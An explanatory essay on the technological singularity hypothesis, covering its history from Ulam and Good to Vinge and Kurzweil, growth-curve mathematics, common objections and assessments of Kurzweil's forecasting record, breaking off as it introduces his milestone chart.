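# The Technological Singularity: Superhuman Machines, Uploaded Minds, Indefinite Lifespan, and the Case for Gradual Arrival

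## What does the singularity hypothesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, changes the world faster than people can foresee or control. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s but have not settled on one version. Most people encounter it as a set of three predictions: machines will far exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual task, people will copy their minds from brains to computers (which researchers call whole brain emulation or uploading), and human lifespan will have no fixed limit.

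An indefinite lifespan, meaning one without a fixed limit, is a weaker idea than immortality, because someone whose body had stopped ageing could still die in a car crash. Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he says is subtly different from living for ever.

Any one of the predictions could come true alone. Superhuman machines could arrive while people still die at ninety, because ageing proved too hard even for very clever researchers or because nobody put the machines to work on it. Uploading needs a scanner that records a brain in enough detail, a computer large enough to run the result, and a good account of how neurons signal to one another. It does not need anyone to understand intelligence well enough to build it from scratch, and an upload running at ordinary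 speed would be no cleverer than the person who was scanned. Decades of ordinary laboratory work could give medicine a way to hold off ageing. Two of the predictions do overlap, because an uploaded mind with backup copies would have escaped bodily ageing, provided the copy is the same person.

### Why the predictions travel together

Kurzweil, an American inventor, did much to combine the claims of the singularity hypothesis. One passage in his magazine essay *Reinventing humanity* contains nearly all of them: people merge with their machines, illness disappears, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) makes almost any product on demand, and people live as long as they choose. He writes that the arrival of such a world "is, in essence, the Singularity".

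The hypothesis links superhuman machines to indefinite lifespan and uploaded minds because advocates expect the machines to do the necessary science. Nobody today knows how to stop ageing or run a scanned human brain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that ever cheaper computing will yield human-level AI by 2029, that people will then use the new tools to defeat the ageing of the body, and that engineers will next enlarge the brain by connecting it to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. Popular accounts often confuse this extension of a living brain with uploading, which makes a copy and may leave the original behind.

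So the prediction of superhuman machines matters most, and the probability of the whole hypothesis depends on how likely uploaded minds and unlimited lifespan would be once such machines exist. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each of the three predictions an even chance and treats them as independent. That reader should give all three together one chance in eight. An advocate might also give superhuman machines an even chance, but think uploading 90 percent likely once they exist, and unlimited lifespan 90 percent likely once both are in place. The advocate should then give all three together about a 40 percent chance. The two agree about the machines but disagree about whether a shortage of intelligence is what holds up medicine and neuroscience, rather than, say, the years that a clinical trial takes.

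### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the acceleration of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines, uploading or lifespan. Just before this passage, Ulam reported von Neumann's remark that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosities might cease, so the context is the future of science and culture.

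In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. An *essential* singularity is a point near which a function approaches no value, not even infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase technically, but if he did, it suits a loss of predictability better than runaway growth. Kurzweil later attributed the sentence to von Neumann and drew from it the idea that human progress is exponential, although "ever accelerating" does not support so strong a claim.

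Seven years after Ulam's memoir, I. J. Good (1965), a mathematician then at Oxford, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He guessed that it would be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement.

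Good also thought the machines would create social problems, but that they might solve these along with the ones "created by microbes and men". He thought they would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, which could happen even if individual people lived no longer than they do now. He cited a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much (a "megakeynes"), but warned that this value could be negative. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

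Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined all three predictions in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The article he adapted from it, *After Life* (1989), estimates the brain's computing power. The retina sends out about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, halving about every two. At that pace, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

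He then asked what people would do once machines had surpassed them. Long life, he wrote, loses much of its point if we must spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby-talk. He proposed uploading so that people could take part in those discoveries. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models the tissue, and lets the patient switch between tissue and program to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The patient can then think a thousand times faster and keep copies in many places, which makes permanent death highly unlikely.

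In Moravec's version, unlimited lifespan is a by-product of uploading. He had little interest in repairing the body because he thought even a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". In Kurzweil's 2024 account, medicine keeps the body alive first, and engineers expand the mind later. Both routes end with people living as long as they like, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

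The word "singularity" took its modern sense from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity and thought that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He noted that von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to have been thinking of normal progress.

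Vinge added the claim that people cannot foresee what would follow the singularity. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and humans could not predict what would come after them. Science-fiction writers, he reported, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He did not assume that this future would be pleasant, and counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities.

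He also distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts, at any speed, would produce any human insight. By that standard, a thousandfold increase in speed would make Moravec's patient only weakly superhuman.

Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. Unlike most writers on the subject, he also described what would happen if it never came. If brains were far more powerful than most of his colleagues believed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware improvements would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue them. People would have very powerful computers that never began to think, in what would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

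Kurzweil added a timetable and a general law to support it. Under his law of accelerating returns, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. From this he predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. His definition has changed slightly, from a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, in his 2005 book, to an event in which merging with AI multiplies human intelligence millions of times, in his 2024 book. In both books, whether the Singularity looks like the break in history that Vinge described depends on the observer. It will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves, but those who have will think quickly enough to keep up.

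### One word, several hypotheses

The word "singularity" had come to cover so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and risks of AI, divided them into three schools of thought on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a moderate core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when inventions such as AI will arrive.

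The core claim of Vinge's *event horizon* school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from anything we know. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, just as one could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing chess as well as it did.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that minds that improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement set off an average of only 0.9 more, the chain would die out after about ten improvements in total.

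The core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon claim because it predicts what happens after minds beyond ours take over. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim because progress should speed up sharply once the minds behind it run at the speed of transistors, making the old curve far too slow. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, since a rapid ascent to superintelligence is a prediction about a future that is supposed to be unpredictable.

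The strong event-horizon claim looks the weakest of the three. The chess example establishes only that a spectator cannot predict Deep Blue's next move. He can still predict the result, saying with some confidence that Deep Blue will beat him.

All three schools define the singularity in terms of the pace of progress or superhuman minds. None of their definitions includes uploading or unlimited lifespan, so a person could fully accept an intelligence explosion and remain undecided about both.

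### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Whether the term "singularity" is literal or figurative depends on the shape of the growth curve. Let x be a measure of technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys. Let x0 be its value today, t the time from now, and k a positive constant.

In exponential growth the rate of increase is proportional to the level already reached:

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x0·e^(kt).

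The doubling time is about 0.69/k and never changes. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

At t = 1/(k·x0), the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. Growing from any level x to 2x takes a time of 1/(2kx), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Of the three curves, only this one has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

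Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling L:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), with the solution x(t) = L/(1 + (L/x0 − 1)·e^(−kt)).

While x is small compared with L, the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half the ceiling, L, and then slows toward zero.

Suppose all three start at x0 = 1 with k = 0.1 and time in years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

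| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 46 | 99.5 | no value | 50.1 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

After two years the curves are within 3 percent of one another, so someone whose measurements are off by a few percent could not tell which curve the data follow. By year 10 one curve has gone to infinity, while the exponential and logistic curves are still less than 2 percent apart. The exponential doesn't reach double the logistic value until year 46.

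Kurzweil forecasts exponential growth. He states explicitly that growth rates will remain finite and that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. He also reports "double" exponential growth in some technologies, where the growth rate k itself rises exponentially. This is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date.

His idea of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend turns explosive, is harder to defend. An exponential curve has no such point, because any ten-year stretch has the same shape as any other once the vertical axis is rescaled. Where the knee appears depends on the scale chosen for the graph.

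In Kurzweil's best-known illustration of exponential growth, a lake owner sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water, assumes he can safely go on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered, since seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. The story is a good warning about how suddenly exponential growth becomes visible. But the pads stop spreading once they cover the lake, so their growth over its full course is much closer to an S-curve than to an exponential.

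A hyperbolic trend cannot continue to its end either, because no physical quantity becomes infinite. Even if the curve fits the data well, something must break the trend before the date in the formula. Early data, however smooth, are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the columns. That choice requires knowing what drives the growth and what might eventually limit it.

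## Why do many people dismiss the singularity at first hearing?

Most people who dismiss the singularity do so before seeing any evidence about technological growth. Some objections are technical, such as that technologies follow S-curves or that research meets a "complexity brake" as its problems get harder, but the usual first reactions are not. The idea sounds like religion, and its believers seem to want it badly. Its predicted dates have slipped. It resembles other imagined futures that never arrived, and people use the word to mean different things. Some of these reactions are more reasonable than others, and they don't apply equally to superhuman machines, uploading and unlimited lifespan.

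### The resemblance to religion

Critics nicknamed the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". In one Protestant account of the end times, the Rapture is the moment when God lifts living believers to heaven and spares them death, and critics saw a parallel with the prediction that machines will soon free people from their mortal bodies. In 2005 the journalist Alex Beam called the singularity "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture". The philosopher John Gray likened it to apocalyptic myths in which an event that transforms the world is about to interrupt history.

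Charles Stross, who writes science fiction about the singularity, kept getting email from readers of his novel *Accelerando* who assumed he believed in it. He replied in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), where he summed up his case by saying that Santa Claus doesn't exist and ended by declaring himself done with "computational theology". Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* describes a follow-up in which he named Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox thinker who hoped that science would raise the dead, as a forerunner of the idea.

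Most of Stross's essay makes arguments unrelated to religion. He admits he cannot prove that runaway AI or uploading will never happen, but he thinks superhuman AI is unlikely because human-equivalent AI would have to come first, and he doubts anyone has much reason to build that. He argues that buyers want machines that understand their needs, not ones that sleep, laze about or have plans of their own. So he expects "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". One reader commented that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-willed machine tomorrow. Stross's argument also has a gap, because Good's ultraintelligent machine has to design machines better than people do, and it could do that without being lazy or moody.

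Stross expects religious believers to be the fiercest opponents of uploading, because a working upload would suggest that a mind needs no immortal soul. If he is right, uploading competes with religion by offering what religion offers, so it will look like religion whether or not it works.

The usual reply to the comparison with religion is that a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and the resemblance to Genesis no longer counted against the idea.

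The comparison is still useful because when people hold a belief for consolation, their numbers and confidence are poor evidence for it. A newcomer can therefore reasonably ignore how many engineers are excited about the singularity, but their arguments still need an answer. The logician Selmer Bringsjord called belief in the singularity "fideist", or based on faith. A reader on a LessWrong thread about Stross's follow-up pointed out that Bringsjord's own paper is an attempt to debunk arguments for the singularity. This implies that believers have reasons, perhaps bad ones, and critics need to show what is wrong with them.

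### Wishful thinking

A more specific charge is that believers predict dates that would let them escape death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live until a superhuman AI could work out how to upload them. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for each of them.

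Maes did not keep the data, so Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, made a new collection of predictions. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) named his hypothesis after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same habit with other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its maker is still alive. The "law" is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Kelly's own evidence is weaker than this, since only half the predictors expected the singularity within their lifetimes, even assuming they would live to 100.

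Whether Kurzweil would live to see a singularity in 2045, when he turns 97, depends on the assumed lifespan. He would miss it by 27 years if he lived to 70, as Maes assumes, but would reach it with three years left if he lived to 100, as Kelly assumes.

Larger collections of forecasts do not show the pattern. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and estimated when the predictor would die for 55 of those. If forecasters were choosing dates that let AI save them at the last moment, the dates should cluster around their expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55 (22 percent) fell within five years on either side, compared with about 20 percent if the dates were spread evenly over fifty years.

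AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* applies a different test to a later version of the same data. If people always predicted arrival dates near the end of their own lives, older people would predict shorter waits, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero.

These tests do not refute the whole charge. Neither directly checks Kelly's looser claim that the dates fall somewhere within the forecaster's lifetime. The supposed motive is also the wish to avoid death, and AI Impacts points out that human-level AI does not directly save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might. The pattern could therefore hold for uploading even though it fails for AI, but Maes did not keep the only data on uploading. The same reasoning applies to unlimited lifespan, so a reader has more reason to suspect wishful thinking in forecasts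 about uploading and lifespan than in forecasts about machines.

Many of the people who expect superhuman machines soonest do not look forward to them. The research institute Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These people are not simply predicting that machines will save them, though fear and the wish to be working on something important can also distort a forecast.

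### Missed dates

The best-known forecasts all have dates, but the dates are for different things.

| Forecaster | Date | What the date was for | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Passed; nobody had built one |
| Moravec, 1988 | By 2010 | A supercomputer with the power to match a human brain | Passed; the computing power came, human-level AI did not |
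| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2040 | Human-level AI, with machines far beyond it by 2050 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | The Singularity | Not yet due |

Two of the six dates have passed. Good was wrong, but the hardware Moravec predicted arrived, if anything, sooner than he expected. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator ran at more than three times the ten trillion instructions a second that he thought a brain needed, though nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does.

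Armstrong and Sotala distinguish problems that can be solved by "grind", meaning money and steady work, from problems that need a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, and the falling cost of computing is the best example. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because nobody can predict when an insight will come. A forecaster who says that AI will arrive by a certain year because computers will match the brain by then has treated the whole problem as grind. Such a forecast needs an argument that no insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often leave it out.

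Moravec postponed his predicted date for human-level AI by thirty years within a decade, but Kurzweil has kept to 2029. The wait he predicts has therefore shrunk from 24 years in 2005 to about three now.

The joke that AI is always twenty years away has some truth to it. Of the 62 expert predictions in the database, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Moravec's first predicted date was 22 years away when he published it. A date like that is close enough to make the forecaster's work look relevant, but far enough away that nobody will check it during his career. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the distribution of how far ahead they had placed AI was much the same as for the rest.

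Nobody should therefore put much trust in anyone's date, including a sceptic's. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about when AI will arrive. This uncertainty doesn't imply that AI is a long way off, because a forecaster who cannot tell whether it will take twenty years or fifty also cannot tell whether it will take twenty or five.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil is the easiest forecaster to check because he has published hundreds of dated predictions. Admirers cite his record as a reason to believe his predictions for 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) repeats Bill Gates's remark that nobody was better at predicting the future of AI, but notes that some independent estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy are much lower than his own.

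Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, assessed his own predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book he wrote in the 1990s. Of what he counted as 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he thought they were only a few years from coming true, for a total of 127, or 86 percent. He rated another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

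Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the AI database, found this hard to accept and asked for volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the same book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements, which nine people marked on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers scored the predictions separately through the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

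| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

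Much of the gap between the first row and the next two comes from how generously the scorer interprets the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore colourful iPods on their blouses. Few readers in the 1990s would have understood the prediction that way.

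The result also depends on how the text is split into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a passage whose only bold claim was wrong. Another reader, who would count a prediction as correct only if every part was right, thought 10 to 20 percent was a fairer score.

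Kurzweil has also made the claim stronger over time. In 2010 he said that the book's predictions were for decades, not years, and used this to excuse the ones that were late. He later told Fortune (2017) that 78 percent of the predictions were right "exactly to the year".

The volunteers' figures are the better guide because the volunteers had less at stake, but the figures are rough. The two groups differ by 12 points on the same predictions, and some assessors may not have known what was already on sale. The scores also lack a baseline, because nobody else made a comparable list in the 1990s. Many of the predictions were quite specific, so a score of 30 percent is better than it would be for yes-or-no questions, and Armstrong thought it well above chance. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

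The kinds of mistake matter more here than the total. The assessors unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, several of them about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to fool people about who was in the room. They gave the highest marks to predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political problem despite strong encryption. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil consistently expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. He predicted carbon nanotube computer chips by 2019, which was far off, and machine translation in ordinary conversation, which arrived just in time. This is one reader's impression, not a count, but if it is right, Kurzweil's record supports his forecast for AI more than his forecasts for the body and the brain.

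Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil gets the events right but the timing wrong. Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 if everything he foresaw in 1999 came ten years late, or in 2059 if it took twice as long as he expected. Armstrong doubted that the errors followed any such rule.

### Imagined futures that never came

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. The domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, nuclear-powered cars and jet-pack commuting that people pictured in his childhood had never arrived. He added that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

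Pinker is right that imagining a future doesn't prove it will happen, but his list of failed predictions is weak evidence too, because he chose which ones to include. Someone else could list moon landings and video calls. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are a fairer sample, because he wrote them down twenty years in advance and could not leave out the ones that failed. About a quarter turned out true or mostly true. That record is a good reason to be wary of any particular vision of the future, but it doesn't support Pinker's claim that there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity.

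Some items on Pinker's list also failed because too few people wanted them. Engineers have built jet packs, but almost nobody commutes with them because they are expensive, loud and dangerous. A treatment that stopped ageing would have plenty of customers.

The remark about pixie dust is the stronger part of his objection. It applies directly to Moravec's first forecast, because computers reached the predicted processing power without the predicted intelligence. It is weaker against Good, who argued from what a machine would do once it could design machines and did not claim that fast hardware would be enough.

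### A vague word

Grady Booch, a computer scientist, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the singularity is so imprecise, and so full of "emotional and historic baggage", that it is hard to discuss rationally. The problem has got worse since technology executives began to announce in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity was already under way, which critics see as a redefinition. If one person means a rupture in history and another means a year of strong progress in software, they can agree on the facts and still argue about whether the singularity has happened.

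Booch's complaint is fair, but it is an objection to the word. Armstrong and Sotala recommend asking what the speaker expects to observe, as with any forecast about AI. Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person, which needs little interpretation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to work out from the paper what would count as one.

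Claims about superhuman machines and unlimited lifespan are fairly easy to check. The forecasters in Epoch AI's account had a clear definition of superhuman machines as ones that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Lifespan is even easier to check, because countries publish death rates by age. Uploading is harder, because behavioural tests could show that a copy acts like the person who was scanned, but not that it *is* that person. The claim that change will happen faster than people can foresee is harder still to check, because nobody has said how much surprise would confirm it.

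### Sceptics who changed their minds

In 2006 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, criticized Kurzweil for not being rigorous enough. He argued that exponential growth in technology is a tendency, not a physical law, and that exponential curves have no "knee". Even so, he did not rule out a singularity in the distant future. ChatGPT and other recent systems later led him to think that dramatic technological change could be near.

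His earlier objections are still correct. He changed his mind because of how working machines performed, so his change of view is evidence about AI but hardly any evidence about uploading or lifespan. It also shows that a person can reject Kurzweil's argument and still move closer to Kurzweil's conclusion.

Opinion has also shifted more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and forecasters with good track records. In its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both the experts and the forecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had about nine months earlier. This suggests that events had moved faster than they expected. It is weaker evidence about which way their forecasts will move next, because a panel that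 expects to raise its forecasts next year should raise them now.

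## Does technology accelerate in the way the predictions need?

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology has been speeding up for as long as it has existed and will keep speeding up through this century. His predictions require progress to accelerate in brain scanning and medicine as well as in computers.

### The law of accelerating returns

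Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each round of invention goes faster because people use the tools from the previous round, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. A technology that gets cheaper and better also attracts more money, which speeds up its development further.

Any single method eventually reaches a limit. Engineers can shrink transistors only until they are a few atoms wide, so progress from shrinking them follows an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that by the time one method levels off, somebody has found another with its own S-curve, so overall progress stays exponential. He counts five methods in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

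The argument depends on a successor technology appearing each time. Kurzweil expects this because one has appeared at least four times in computing, and because he thinks innovation feeds on existing tools and human ingenuity, which it does not use up as rabbits use up grass. But computing is an example one would choose after seeing which fields had kept growing. A contributor to the online discussion *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* offered transport as a counterexample, saying that it progressed very rapidly for decades and then hardly at all for four decades. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, and no airline has flown them that fast since.

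Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, dW/dt = bV. Then dW/dt = abW, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

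The prediction depends mostly on the second assumption, that doubling computers' power doubles the rate at which they produce new knowledge about building computers, however much people already know. If doubling the power instead multiplies that rate by only 1.4, the square root of two, because the easy discoveries have already been made, then with constant spending knowledge grows in proportion to the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. Kurzweil's evidence for his version of the assumption is that its curve fits the twentieth-century data.

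The essay also contains a forecast that can now be checked. Kurzweil wrote in January 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, "in only 25 calendar years". Those years ended in January 2026. Progress has no standard unit, but Kurzweil offered a rough scale. He wrote that fundamental changes of method, such as the World Wide Web, then took "only a few years", and that this interval was halving every decade. If "a few" means three, there should have been about fourteen such changes in the first twenty years. A generous list might include smartphones, social media, deep learning, gene editing and mRNA vaccines, but it would still fall well short of fourteen.

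Some critics read more into the law than it contains. Kurzweil later stated that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the world would repeat them in fourteen years, then again in seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Bess continues the halving and calls the result absurd. Endless halving would be absurd, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28, so infinitely many twentieth centuries of progress would fit in before 2028. But a pace that doubles every decade does not keep halving the intervals. It gives intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which never add up to a finite limit, so the law implies enormous progress but not infinite progress by any date.

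### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's better evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations a second each performed per $1,000. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The economist William Nordhaus confirmed the improvement in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), estimating that performance had risen at least 1.7 trillion times since people calculated by hand. But he found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, where Kurzweil saw gradual acceleration.

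Kurzweil built the bend into a formula that matches the twentieth-century machines. Extended forward, the formula implies a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023. But the doubling time has grown longer. Researchers at Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors (the chips on which most AI now runs) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that the number of calculations per second that a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years.

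The difference adds up quickly. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection) and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. That is roughly 50 trillion per $1,000, or one four-hundredth of his figure. With the cruder 8-bit arithmetic that many AI programs can use, the card reaches about one-fiftieth. The card's 2025 successor was faster but more expensive, and at list price it offered almost exactly the same amount of 32-bit arithmetic per dollar.

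Kurzweil did better on supercomputers. He expected one to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 had passed that estimate by 2013. As with Moravec's forecast, though, human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

These problems also affect the 2045 date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much computing would greatly disrupt human society. In an early step, $1,000 buys 100 million billion calculations a second in the early 2030s. If we start from the 2025 card's 8-bit speed and assume a doubling every two and a half years, that step would not come until around 2045.

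This is consistent with rapid progress in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading AI systems has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than chips have got cheaper. Most of the difference came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Rising spending can look exactly like Kurzweil's law for a while, but it depends on investors and can't outgrow the economy for long.

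### The milestone chart

Kurzweil also offers a chart of the whole history of life and technology. Each point is an important event, such as the appearance of the first cells or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes go up in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which seems to show that progress has been accelerating for billions of years.

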